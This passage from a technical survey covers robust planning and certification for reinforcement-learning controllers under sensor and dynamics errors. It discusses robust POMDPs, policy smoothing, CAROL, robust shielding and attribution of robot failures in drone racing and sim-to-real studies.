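Bovy and colleagues call this property stickiness. Full stickiness gives the static adversary described earlier, which must keep its choices, and zero stickiness gives the dynamic one. In their delivery drone example, a dented blade causes a constant drift and the wind causes a changing one. Each unknown can have its own stickiness, so one model could combine a constant wear rate with a sensor whose accuracy changes with the light.

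The two assumptions give the same optimal value in an sa-rectangular robust MDP, but Bovy and colleagues prove that the values can differ in a robust POMDP. In their example, the agent receives one of two signals and then picks an action, and an unknown probability q affects the reward after either signal. If q must be the same after both signals, the agent can choose its actions so that any q that lowers its reward after one signal raises it equally after the other, which guarantees a value of 66⅔. If nature can pick a different q after each signal, the losses and gains no longer have to cancel, and the best guarantee is 65½.

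Their value formula also shows how much the guarantee can suffer from assuming the wrong kind of nature. The hedging policy guarantees only 62⅔ if nature can choose again, while the policy built for that case still guarantees 65½ if nature cannot. In a larger version of the example, the best guarantee is 74.0 under full stickiness, 70.8 under zero stickiness, and 71.9 if nature has to fix a probability only after it may have affected a transition. These are small, artificial problems, so the gap in realistic tasks could be smaller or larger.

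The same question arises in an SA-MDP if the agent has memory. In the ring, such an agent could decode the fixed adversary, so a guarantee that relies on memory must specify whether the adversary may change.

### Who moves first

The order of moves within a step can matter far more. In another example from Bovy and colleagues, the agent picks one of two actions to win 300. One action wins with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action before setting p, the agent wins with probability 0.1 whichever action it picks, so its expected reward is 30. If nature must set p first, the agent can choose by coin toss and expect 150. The state is fully visible, so the difference comes only from the order of moves.

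For a physical cause that does not react to the agent, such as a manufacturing defect, it is reasonable to assume that nature moves once, before the agent does. A person who spoofs a sensor, however, can watch the agent and change tactics.

Published algorithms make different assumptions about when nature chooses the model and whether it can choose again, and papers often leave these assumptions unstated. Of six earlier methods that Bovy and colleagues classified, four let nature choose again at every step, after the agent acts, and two have it choose once, before the agent acts. Saghafian intended one of the four for a single fixed but unknown model, but the algorithm solves the version in which nature chooses at every step. Its guarantee still holds for a fixed model but can be pessimistic.

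### Value iteration over beliefs

In an ordinary POMDP with a finite horizon, the value of a belief b is

V(b) = max over α of Σₛ b(s) α(s),

where each vector α lists what one plan is worth from each state. For the machine, running is worth 0 if it is sound and −10 if it is worn, and an overhaul is worth −6 in both cases. The overhaul is better when the belief in "worn" exceeds 0.6. In larger problems the number of vectors grows very quickly, so point-based value iteration computes the best vector only at a sample of beliefs.

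The robust version also has to find the worst-case model at each sampled belief. *Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems* (2026) does this by adapting an algorithm that Osogami published in 2015. The patient's cancer state is hidden, and the uncertain quantities are the probabilities of moving between cancer states. For each action, a linear program finds the worst-case probabilities and the vectors needed for the next round.

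The program is linear because the observation probabilities are known. If the transition and observation probabilities are both uncertain, the calculation contains products of two unknowns, P(s'|s,a) and O(o|s'). The designer can avoid these products by treating the joint probability of the next state and the reading as one unknown. For the machine, the constraint would be that between 80% and 90% of moves to the worn state produce a "worn" reading. The drawback is that the worst case can then include a sensor whose accuracy depends on the machine's previous condition.

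Separate intervals for each combination of state and reading would be looser still. Starting from a sound machine, the combination "worn and reads worn" has probability at most 0.18, and "worn and reads sound" at most 0.04. Separate intervals would let nature set both to their maximum, and the machine would then wear out with probability 0.22, above the limit of 0.2.

### What no algorithm can decide

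*Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that robust POMDPs are equivalent to two-player games in which neither player necessarily sees the full state. The result covers logical goals, such as never entering a dangerous state, and sa-rectangular uncertainty sets with finitely many corners. Each problem can be converted into the other in polynomial time, so known results about these games also apply to robust POMDPs.

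Suppose a designer wants to know whether any policy keeps a robot out of danger forever with at least a given probability, whatever nature does. An algorithm can always answer this for a robust MDP, but the question is undecidable for a robust POMDP, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. If the robot must instead avoid danger in every possible run, the question is decidable for a robust POMDP, but answering it can take exponential time, compared with linear time for a robust MDP.

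Planning with uncertain sensors and dynamics is difficult mostly because the state is hidden. Even for an ordinary POMDP, finding an optimal policy over an infinite horizon is undecidable in general. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) establishes an equivalence between robust (PO)MDPs and games for goals stated as rewards. For a finite horizon, Bovy and colleagues prove that an optimal robust policy exists and that the agent loses nothing by announcing it in advance. Their paper left open whether the same holds for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon.

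### Finite-memory controllers

Limiting the policy's memory makes the problem more manageable. A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory nodes. Each node prescribes an action, and each observation determines the next node. Once the controller is fixed, the pair of true state and memory node forms a Markov chain, and the designer can compute the controller's worst-case return over the uncertain probabilities.

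One way to find a good controller is to alternate between finding the worst model for the current controller and improving the controller for that model. A 2025 method by Galesloot and co-authors does this for intervals on the transition probabilities and can be extended to observations. Other work replaces the intervals with a list of complete models, such as one for each supplier a machine might have come from. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) studies this discrete uncertainty, and *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) optimizes one finite-memory policy for the worst model on the list. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies deep reinforcement learning to the same kind of problem.

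*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wrong the sensor model can be before a finished controller's expected return falls by more than a chosen amount. Each observation probability may change by up to δ. For the machine, δ = 0.05 lets a nominal accuracy of 0.85 vary from 0.8 to 0.9. A larger δ can never improve the worst-case return, so the algorithm finds the largest tolerable δ by repeatedly halving the search interval.

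Their algorithm has one version for a constant sensor error and one for an error that may depend on the history. The difference matters for a rover that measures the size and then the texture of the sand grains in a corridor. It can cross if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular. Suppose they are large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. If it measured the size correctly, a false "smooth" reading sends it into the corridor. If it mistook the grains for small, the same reading keeps it out. A constant error that makes "smooth" more likely therefore hurts in the first case and helps in the second, whereas a history-dependent error can do harm in both.

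The history-dependent version is easier to compute, taking polynomial time where the constant version can take exponential time. Nature's choices need to depend only on the controller's current memory node. The resulting tolerance is never larger than the one for a constant error, so a designer can safely use it for both kinds of error. Kraske and colleagues validated this version on standard test problems, including a rover that samples three rocks on a 5 × 5 grid, and report that their algorithms scale to problems with tens of thousands of states.

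The analysis assumes that readings impossible in the nominal model stay impossible, so it does not cover faults that produce such readings. It also holds the transition kernel fixed, so the tolerance for the machine's sensor would hold only for the assumed wear rate.

The second restriction seems removable in the history-dependent version. To keep the sensor's probabilities consistent, Kraske and colleagues split each time step in two: the state changes first, then the reading arrives. Only the second half-step has intervals. Adding intervals to the first, such as 0.1 to 0.2 for the machine's wear rate, would give a lower bound on the controller's return under errors in both the sensor and the dynamics, using the same kind of calculation. The bound would be pessimistic for a machine with a constant wear rate, because the calculation would allow the rate to change at every step.

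## Certifying returns when observations and dynamics both deviate

A certificate against one kind of error usually assumes that the other is absent. For the braking robot, a certificate against both is a single inequality. If the rangefinder reads up to e metres too long, the robot may start braking as late as 0.8 − e metres from the wall. If the floor allows a deceleration of a, the robot needs 2/a metres to stop from 2 m/s. It therefore stops in time whenever

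2/a < 0.8 − e.

With a perfect sensor, any floor that allows more than 2.5 m/s² is safe. With reading errors of up to 0.2 m, the floor must allow more than 3.33 m/s².

The robot stops in time on a dry floor with sensor errors of 0.2 m, and it stops in time with a perfect sensor on a floor that limits braking to 3 m/s². With both the sensor errors and the lower braking limit, it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. Separate certificates for observation errors and for changed dynamics would miss this collision.

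A neural network has no such formula. A robust POMDP can represent both errors, but the interval calculations for a fixed controller only work with a finite number of states, and a robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many.

### A bound for both errors

For a general bound, suppose that perturbing the observation changes the policy's action probabilities by at most κ in total variation distance, and that the true transition kernel differs from the nominal one by at most β for every state and action. Rewards depend on the state and action and lie between 0 and R, so every value lies between 0 and R/(1−γ).

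Let D be the largest gap, over all states, between the nominal value and the value with both errors present. One step adds up as follows:

1. The attack shifts at most κ of the action probability. Action values span at most R/(1−γ), so this costs at most κR/(1−γ).
2. The true kernel shifts at most β of the next-state probability. The next state's value has the same span but is discounted once, so this costs at most γβR/(1−γ).
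3. From the next state onwards, the remaining gap is at most D, discounted to γD.

So D ≤ (κ + γβ)R/(1−γ) + γD, which gives

D ≤ (κ + γβ)R/(1−γ)².

When β = 0, this is the corrected SA-MDP value bound. A wrong transition lowers the return slightly less than a wrong action does because its effect starts one step later.

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and κ = β = 0.001, the bound is 19.9 out of a possible 100. At κ = β = 0.01 it is 199, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100.

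Part of this excess comes from the derivation, which keeps charging for new mistakes after a run is already ruined. A tighter argument imagines the nominal run and the disturbed run side by side, making the same random choices whenever they can. They stay identical through one more step with probability at least (1−κ)(1−β), and only the first difference matters, because after it the loss is at most everything that remains. Summing over the possible times of that first difference gives

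D ≤ [κ + γβ(1−κ)] / [1 − γ(1−κ)(1−β)] · R/(1−γ).

| κ = β | Simple bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.99 | 1.95 |
| 0.001 | 19.9 | 16.6 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 66.7 |
| 0.1 | 1,990 | 95.5 |

The tighter bound cannot be improved using κ and β alone, because the loss equals that bound in a task where a wrong action or a wrong transition ends all further reward. A better certificate has to use more information about the task or the policy.

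Because total variation distance ignores how far apart the outcomes are, β is 1 for the wet floor and the guarantee is vacuous. The bound is better suited to cases where the probabilities in a random system change slightly, such as when a slip rate rises from 0.100 to 0.101.

### Policy smoothing

One way to use more information is to measure the policy's return directly. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy sees it. The attacker has a budget τ, which means that the squares of its changes to all observed numbers may sum to at most τ² over the whole run. The certificate is then computed in three steps.

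1. Run the noisy policy many times without an attacker and record each return.
2. For each threshold C, compute a lower confidence limit p on the probability that the return is at least C.
3. Under any attack within the budget, that probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution.

Suppose 91.4% of 10,000 runs succeed. A standard inequality for sampled distributions subtracts about 0.014 at 95% confidence, which gives a lower bound of p = 0.90 on the success probability. An attacker with τ = σ/2 can then reduce that probability to no lower than 0.78, and one with τ = σ to no lower than 0.61.

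Adding the guarantees at successive return thresholds gives a lower bound on the expected return. If the return is at least 50 with probability 0.99 and at least 100 with probability 0.90, its mean without an attack is at least 50 × 0.99 + 50 × 0.90 = 94.5. At τ = σ, the guaranteed probabilities fall to 0.91 and 0.61, which lowers the bound on the mean to about 76.

The difficult part of the proof is that the attacker can react. Its perturbation at step 10 may depend on everything that happened in the first nine steps, including the effects of the noise, so the perturbed observations no longer follow a simple shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues show that no reactive attacker can do more harm, in the worst case over environments and policies, than one that uses its whole budget to change a single number in the first observation. The formula therefore doesn't depend on the length of the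 run or the number of observed values.

This makes the guarantee from smoothing much stronger than one obtained by adding up losses step by step. Suppose an attacker moves each reading by 0.025σ for 200 steps. Each change shifts the action probabilities by at most about 0.01, so by the step-by-step argument, up to 87% of runs could go differently. But the total budget is 0.025σ × √200, or 0.35σ, and for that budget policy smoothing guarantees that a success rate of 0.90 stays above 0.82.

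On Pong and on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the certified average return was higher than the return undefended agents earned under a practical attack. But in long tasks with many sensors, a fixed total budget allows only mild attacks. The attacks on the simulated Ant described earlier could change 111 numbers by 0.15 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, that adds up to a budget of about 50, far more than could be certified with any amount of noise the agent could tolerate.

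### Rollouts from the wrong physics

Every run used to compute the certificate comes from one environment. If the deployed robot has different dynamics, p does not apply to it, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The side-by-side argument extends the guarantee to small changes in the transition probabilities. If the true kernel differs by at most β at each step, a run of T steps goes differently with probability at most 1 − (1−β)^T, whatever the attacker does. With β = 0.001 and 200 steps, this bound is 0.18, so the guarantee of 0.78 at τ = σ/2 falls to 0.60. With β = 0.01, the bound is 0.87, which exceeds 0.78, so no guarantee remains.

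A designer could instead use domain randomization for the runs. The proof by Kumar and colleagues allows this because it does not require the environment to be Markovian. A hidden floor can be drawn at the start of each run and kept throughout, and the attacker may know which floor was drawn. The certificate then bounds the average over the draws. Suppose nine floors in ten are dry and the robot always succeeds on them, but the tenth is wet and it always crashes there. Then p is 0.90 and the certified success rate at τ = σ/2 is 0.78, although the true rate on a wet floor is zero.

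The average is the right quantity for a fleet of robots whose floors occur in those proportions. To guarantee the return on each floor, the designer needs a separate batch of runs for each one. With 20 floors and 10,000 runs per floor, raising the sampling allowance from 0.014 to 0.018 is enough for all 20 certificates to hold together with 95% confidence. The lowest certificate then covers both an attack and an unknown floor, provided the real floor is on the list. Covering floors between the listed ones also requires showing that the return changes slowly with friction, which is not true near the friction at which the robot just stops in time.

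### Training for a better certificate

Smoothing noise lowers the return even without an attack, and the guaranteed return falls quickly as the attack budget grows. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains policies to reduce both losses. Its method, CAMP, applies to agents that choose among a few actions by their Q-values. It adds a penalty whenever the best action's Q-value exceeds the second-best's by less than a target margin, because a wide margin makes the choice harder to change. Applying the penalty directly inflated the Q-values and destabilized learning, so CAMP trains a second, ordinary network on the rewards. The main network learns to imitate that network's choices while widening the margins.

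Wang and colleagues tested CAMP on Cartpole, a highway-driving simulator and three Atari games, using 10,000 runs to compute each certificate. The gain was largest on a version of Cartpole that shows the agent five successive frames. CAMP doubled the certified return there for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0 at σ = 0.4, compared with training on noisy observations alone. The gains on the Atari games were smaller. Training with CAMP took about twice as long on most tasks. CAMP still certifies by policy smoothing, so it raises the guaranteed return but does not widen the set of errors that the guarantee covers.

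The 2026 certificate by Li and colleagues for risk-sensitive objectives also uses noisy observations and a budget for the whole run, but it bounds the exponential score instead of the mean. The attacker's options are too complicated to search, so the method replaces them with a larger, simpler set that contains every distribution over runs within a certain divergence of the undisturbed one. Finding the worst case over that set reduces to a convex problem with two unknowns, which the method solves from sampled runs. To size the set, the method assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' result supports this assumption for a Euclidean budget. The formulation also allows p-norm budgets with p above 2, but there an attacker can achieve a larger total change in Euclidean norm by spreading it over many steps, so the assumption would need a separate proof.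 The experiments use only the 1-norm and the 2-norm.

In those experiments, on Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem, training with some risk aversion gave higher certified scores than risk-neutral training, mostly at large budgets. On Lunar Lander, the certificates improved as the risk parameter went from −0.3 to −0.7 but declined at −0.8. A possible explanation, from the maintenance problem, is that a risk-averse operator repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so a misread condition changes the decision less often. An operator who is too cautious, however, pays for needless repairs.

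The results at large budgets deserve some caution. On Lunar Lander, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, so a budget of 0.2 already allows a total variation distance of 0.95 between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. An attacker with that budget can make almost any outcome likely, so the guarantee depends mainly on how bad the policy's worst runs are. That may be why policies trained to avoid bad runs do best at large budgets.

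Li and colleagues hold the transition kernel fixed, but the exponential score can also bound returns when the kernel changes, although the paper does not use it this way. As with the earlier bound on the walking robot's losses, the expected return under a different model is at least the score minus a penalty, which is the KL divergence between the two models divided by the absolute value of the risk parameter. This holds for each attack separately, so it also holds for the certified worst case.

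If the machine wears out 20% faster than modelled, the KL divergence per step is at most about 0.015 at any stage of wear. Over 20 steps it is at most 0.3, and with a risk parameter of −0.3 the guarantee on the expected cost worsens by at most 1, which is half the repair cost. This bound assumes unscaled costs, whereas the experiments normalize them. In a deterministic simulator the correction is useless because the divergence is infinite.

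### CAROL

Wet floors and weak motors move the next state by a small distance, so a certificate for them has to measure distance. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, do this with a learned model of the environment. Abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification, runs a program on whole sets of inputs at once. Their method, CAROL, uses boxes, which give a lower and an upper limit for every number in the state:

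1. Train a neural network to predict the next state, and measure an error size that its predictions stay within 90% of the time.
2. Draw a starting state. The first box contains only that state.
3. Widen the box by the largest sensor error, to cover every reading the policy might receive.
4. Pass the widened box through the policy network to get a box of possible actions.
5. Pass the boxes of true states and actions through the model, and widen the result by the model's error. This gives the next box of true states and a range of rewards.
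6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 to the end of the horizon, and add up the lowest rewards.
7. Average the totals over many starting states and random draws.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a state that starts at 1. The policy's action equals its reading of the state, which can be off by up to 0.5. The reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is the same sum plus random noise that averages to zero. The first action is between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward is at least 1.5. The next state lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and the next reading between 1 and 3, so the second reward is at least 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The two-step return is therefore at least 4, compared with 6 without an attack.

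If the model's prediction of the next state could also be wrong by 0.1, the state could be as low as 1.4 and the reading as low as 0.9, which would lower the guarantee to 3.8. The model error counts twice because it lowers both the state and the reading that the policy acts on.

The bound is exact in this example, but boxes are often far too wide. In the temperature-controlled tank with a = 0.9 and k = 0.5, a warm tank is always cooled, so each step shrinks a deviation to 0.4 of its size. A box doesn't record which action goes with which temperature, so it has to allow for a warm tank being heated, which multiplies the deviation by 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 at each step. After ten steps the box allows a deviation of 35ε, whereas the true limit is 0.83ε. CAROL trains with plain boxes because they are fast, and certifies with a tighter method that tracks some of these links through the networks.

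### How far CAROL's certificates reach

Yang and colleagues trained policies on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. The robustness part of the training covered only one step ahead. In the main certification tests, sensor errors were at most 1/255 (about 0.004) per observed number, 13 to 19 times smaller than in training. The certified returns were no longer good once the horizon reached 10 steps on Ant and 20 steps on HalfCheetah. A full run has up to 1,000 steps.

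CAROL's certified returns were still consistently higher than those of SA-PPO (the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues), a similar method, and the undefended base algorithm. Its advantage was less consistent under an actual attack with perturbations of the size used in training. On HalfCheetah, CAROL's return was 3,962, compared with 3,410 for the best alternative. On Walker2d, its return was 3,774, below SA-PPO's 4,444. The two methods were level on Hopper and Ant.

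Repeating the certification with the model error set to zero raised the certified returns, but they followed much the same pattern. Reasonable certificates extended to clearly longer horizons only on Walker2d. On the other tasks, the main limits must therefore be the accumulation of worst-case sensor errors and the width of the boxes.

The 90% confidence level applies to each step. If the errors at different steps are independent, the chance that the model's error stays within its bound for all ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. CAROL's theorem accounts for this by subtracting a term that grows with the horizon from the computed return. It also subtracts an allowance for sampling, which is 0.9 standard deviations of the computed return with 25 starting states and 95% overall confidence. The plotted returns omit both deductions, so they overstate what the theorem guarantees.

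The theorem also requires the error limit to hold in every state. Yang and colleagues measured it on held-out data from ordinary runs, but an attack can push the robot into states that rarely occur in those runs.

CAROL covers two errors at once, but its dynamics error is only the gap between the learned model and the environment that supplied the data. It does not include changes after training, such as a floor becoming wet, which the paper leaves to future work. The calculation could include them. If a wet floor shifts the speed by up to 0.1 m/s per step, the designer can widen each box by that amount as well. The certificate would then cover both wet floors and false readings, but over an even shorter horizon.

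### Checking one action at a time

A designer can also protect individual decisions while the robot is running. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) starts with a trained Q-network and a known limit on each sensor's error. At every step, the method forms a box around the current reading and passes it through the network, layer by layer, to compute a guaranteed lower limit on each action's Q-value over all the states consistent with that reading. The agent takes the action with the highest lower limit.

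Suppose the rangefinder shows 0.9 m and may be off by up to 0.35 m in either direction. The original rule would let the robot roll. But the true distance may be only 0.55 m, and after one more step of rolling the robot would have 0.45 m left and need 0.5 m to stop. The lowest value of rolling is therefore about −93, while braking now is worth at least 9, so the robot brakes.

Everett and colleagues demonstrated the method on Cartpole, Pong and a simulation of collision avoidance among pedestrians. The method changes the decision, whereas a per-step certificate only reports whether a decision is fragile. However, the limits apply to the network's estimate of the Q-value, which may differ from the true value. They also account for error only in the current reading, because the Q-value describes a future in which the policy acts as it did in training. Nor do they cover errors in the dynamics.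 For example, a network trained on dry floors gives braking at 0.8 m a high value on a wet floor too.

Robust shielding covers the opposite error. A shield blocks actions that would make the risk of an unsafe event too high. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build one without knowing the transition probabilities. They sample every action in every state, compute a confidence interval for each transition probability, and use the intervals as an uncertainty set. The shield tracks a budget for the probability of an unsafe event and permits a choice only if the expected remaining budget stays within the current one under the worst transition kernel in the set.

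For example, a robot at the top of a staircase can step quickly, with some chance of falling, or carefully, with none. If the quick step has the walking robot's earlier record of 20 slips in 200 trials, this interval method puts the highest plausible slip rate at about 0.15. If the remaining risk budget is 6%, the shield lets the robot step quickly with probability at most 0.06/0.15 = 0.4. After 20,000 trials with 2,000 slips, the limit rises to 0.58, close to the 0.6 that a known slip rate of 0.1 would allow. A shield that used the estimate of 0.1 from the first 200 trials would have allowed 0.6 immediately, and if the true rate were 0.15, the risk would have been 9%.

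Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe at the confidence level of the intervals, and that the shield does not exclude safe policies needlessly. They tested it on a media-streaming task, a grid world and a version of Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action and an overall confidence of 95%. The robust shields met the safety threshold. Shields built from point estimates often earned high rewards but often missed the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. With few samples the robust shield earned less reward, and on one Pacman variant the intervals were at first too wide to build a shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than these tests.

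The shield must know the part of the true state that matters for safety. If a false reading places the robot far from the stairs, the shield permits the quick step. However, the proof covers every policy that obeys the shield, including one whose own observations an attacker controls. A robot could therefore use an unreliable camera for its policy and a separate, trusted sensor for the shield. An attack on the camera could still ruin the return, but the limit on unsafe events would hold under both the attack and the uncertain dynamics. This makes the joint problem smaller, because the trusted sensor has to measure only the few quantities on which safety depends.

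### What each method covers

| Method | Observation error covered | Dynamics error covered | Main assumptions | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint total variation bound | Any attack that shifts action probabilities by at most κ | Any kernel within β of the nominal one | κ and β hold in every state | Unlimited, with discounting |
| Policy smoothing (Kumar and colleagues), with or without CAMP training | A total budget for the run | None. With randomized physics, the average over the draws | The noisy policy is deployed, in the environment that supplied the runs | Whole run of fixed length |
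| Risk-sensitive certificate (Li and colleagues) | A total budget for the run | None as published. Changes of limited KL divergence after a deduction | As for policy smoothing, with the attack reduced to the first step | Whole run of fixed length |
| CAROL (Yang and colleagues) | A box around every reading | Error of the learned model | The error limit holds in every state reached, and random noise does not depend on the state | Under 10 steps on Ant and under 20 on HalfCheetah for good certificates |
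| Action-value bounds (Everett and colleagues) | A box around the current reading | None | The Q-network is accurate | One decision |
| Robust shield (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | None, unless the shield has its own reliable sensor | Transition probabilities within learned intervals | A finite description of the safety-relevant state. Limits unsafe events, not loss of return | Unlimited |

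## Sensing errors and dynamics errors in robot failures

The robot that hit the wall at 0.6 m/s had a rangefinder error and was braking on a slippery floor. It would have stopped in time with only one of these problems. To find the cause, an engineer can repeat the run with one problem removed. But removing either one prevents the crash, so whichever the engineer removes first will appear to be the only cause.

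Now suppose a second robot has a rangefinder that reads 0.4 m too long and drives on a floor that limits braking to 2 m/s². Either error alone is enough to cause a crash, so the robot still crashes after only one is fixed. Whichever error is fixed second then appears to have been the only cause.

### Rerunning a failure with one error removed

This method, attribution by substitution, takes four sets of runs:

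1. Run the system as it was when it failed.
2. Give the policy the true state in place of the estimated one, and leave the physics alone.
3. Go back to the estimated state and correct the physics.
4. Make both changes.

On a real robot, the true state usually comes from motion capture, in which cameras around the room track markers on the robot. Correcting the physics is harder because the error is in the simulator used to train the policy, not in the real floor. An engineer can change the floor to match the simulator, retrain the policy in a simulator that matches the floor, or reproduce both the sensing and dynamics errors in a simulator and remove them there. Retraining also changes the policy, so it isolates the cause of a failure less cleanly than the other two methods.

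Suppose the four sets of runs have these success rates:

| | Wrong physics | Corrected physics |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated state | 40% | 60% |
| True state | 60% | 95% |

The two repairs together gain 55 points. If the engineer supplies the true state first, sensing accounts for 20 points and physics for 35. Reversing the order swaps these figures. Averaging over both orders gives each 27.5 points, which is its Shapley value in game theory.

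The shares depend on the order even if the errors have nothing to do with each other. Starting from 95%, either error alone lowers success to 60%, so it spoils about 37% of the runs that would have succeeded. If the errors spoil runs independently, about 38% of runs should survive both, close to the 40% in the table. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, a study of robot arms discussed below, measure the departure from independence with a quantity that simplifies to

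Δ = (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²,

where s₀₀ is the success rate with neither error, s₁₁ the rate with both, and s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one. A negative Δ means that the combination is harder than two independent errors would be. Here Δ is 0.003, or almost zero.

Success rates also don't show which runs each repair rescued. Suppose no repair makes a successful run fail. If the two repairs rescue different runs, then out of every 100 runs, 20 need only the true state, 20 need only the corrected physics, and 15 need both. If they rescue the same runs, either repair alone is enough for 20 runs, and 35 need both. To distinguish these cases, the engineer has to start all four sets of runs from the same positions with the same random disturbances, which is easy in a simulator but only roughly possible on hardware.

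Hardware experiments also tend to be small. With 20 runs per condition, success rates of 40% and 60% differ by only 1.3 standard errors.

The order of substitution matters less when one component causes most of the loss. Li, Blank and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?*, applied the same kind of substitution to the parts of a policy. Their simulated arm picks each movement from a library of 256 demonstrated motions, then places and corrects it. Success was 80.2% when a strong reference policy made all these decisions and 63.6% when a learned selector made them. Switching the choice of motion to the selector first lowered success by 2.1 points, and then switching placement and correction lowered it by another 14.6. In the opposite order, switching placement and correction lowered success by 19.0 points, and switching the choice of motion raised it by 2.3. The effect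 of the motion choice changes sign with the order, but placement and correction account for most of the loss either way.

### A drone race under four conditions

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) ran almost exactly this test in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Their system, Swift, flies a small quadcopter through a course of square gates. It estimates the quadcopter's position from an onboard camera and an inertial sensor, and a policy trained in simulation turns that estimate into commands.

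The researchers tested Swift and three alternatives in a simulator, combining true or noisy state estimates with simple or realistic aerodynamics. The alternatives were a policy trained only on simple physics and true states, the same kind of policy trained with randomized observations and dynamics, and a conventional controller that follows a precomputed path. All three completed the course with true states and simple aerodynamics, but none completed a lap when the state was noisy, the aerodynamics were realistic, or both. As with the second braking robot, fixing only one of the two errors would not have let these controllers complete a lap.

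Swift succeeded under all four conditions, with small increases in lap time. The difference came from about 50 seconds of real flight data. An early version of the policy flew the real drone using motion capture, while the onboard system recorded its own estimates. Comparing those estimates with the motion capture gave the perception errors, and comparing the real accelerations with the simulated ones gave the dynamics errors. The perception errors looked random, so the researchers fitted a probability distribution and drew sample errors from it. The dynamics errors were largely repeatable, so averaging the errors from the five most similar recorded moments was enough. The researchers then continued training the policy in a simulator that included both kinds of error.

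Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that comparing Swift with methods that had no real-world data is not entirely fair. When they gave those methods the same model of perception errors, the methods completed more of the course, but only Swift finished it reliably. On a real drone, the quality of the state estimate depends on how well the controller keeps the gates in view, but the simulated perception errors did not include this effect.

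Swift won 15 of 25 real races against three human champions. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. A collision with a gate could come from a wrong position estimate, an unexpected aerodynamic force or a risky plan. Telling these causes apart would require reconstructing and rerunning each flight.

### Leaving one kind of randomization out of training

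An older experiment on a real arm addressed the question by varying how policies were trained. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent policy to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. They randomized 95 simulator parameters and did little to calibrate the simulator. A memoryless policy trained without randomization succeeded in 51% of simulated trials and in none of ten real ones. They then trained more recurrent policies, each without one kind of randomization, and ran them on the arm. The success counts below are calculated from the published rates.

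| Missing from training | Success on the real arm | Successes and trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full policy) | 0.89 | 25 of 28 |
| Observation noise | 0.25 | 3 of 12 |
| Random time between actions | 0.29 | 5 of 17 |
| Random puck friction | 0.48 | 13 of 27 |
| Random link mass | 0.64 | 14 of 22 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that coping with sensor noise and controller latency was important for transfer to the real arm. The success rates suggest that observation noise mattered more than friction, but the trial counts are too small to show this. Fisher's exact test comparing 3 successes in 12 trials with 13 in 27 gives a p-value of about 0.29.

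The drops also can't be added up as shares of the failure, because they sum to 1.90 and the full policy could lose at most 0.89. Each drop measures what one kind of randomization contributes when all the others are present, and several kinds may be necessary at once.

An ablation like this also changes the policy while leaving the robot the same, so it shows which kinds of training variation helped but not necessarily what caused a failure. Motion capture tracked the real puck, so its measured position was probably quite accurate, yet training with noise still made a large difference. The noise may have kept the network from relying on fine details of the simulator's physics, which would make it partly a defence against dynamics error. Running the noise-free policy on the arm with better sensors would help test this explanation. If its success rate stayed near 0.25, sensor noise on the arm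 did not cause the failures.

### Replaying real actions on a humanoid

A more direct way to isolate dynamics errors is to replay recorded actions in simulation instead of running the policy. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this in *ASAP* for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that learned to copy jumps, turns and single-leg balances from videos of people. They recorded the real robot's motion with motion capture and onboard sensors, then started the simulator from a recorded state and applied the recorded action. Because the action is fixed, errors in the policy's observations don't affect the comparison. Apart from measurement error, any gap between the simulated and recorded next states is a dynamics error.

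ASAP trains a second network to close this gap by adjusting the action. With a correction Δa that depends on the state and the action, the next state becomes

s_next = f_sim(s, a + Δa(s, a)),

where f_sim is the original simulator. If the simulated motors are too strong, for instance, the simulated robot can make a jump that the real one cannot, and the correction learns to weaken the leg commands. The researchers then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator and deployed it without the correction. They report lower tracking error than with parameter fitting, domain randomization or a learned correction to the next state, both in transfers to two other simulators and on the real robot.

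The correction can represent a dynamics error only if some change of action would produce the same effect in the simulator. The action adversaries discussed earlier have the same limitation, which is why they could not reproduce stronger gravity on a joint without a motor.

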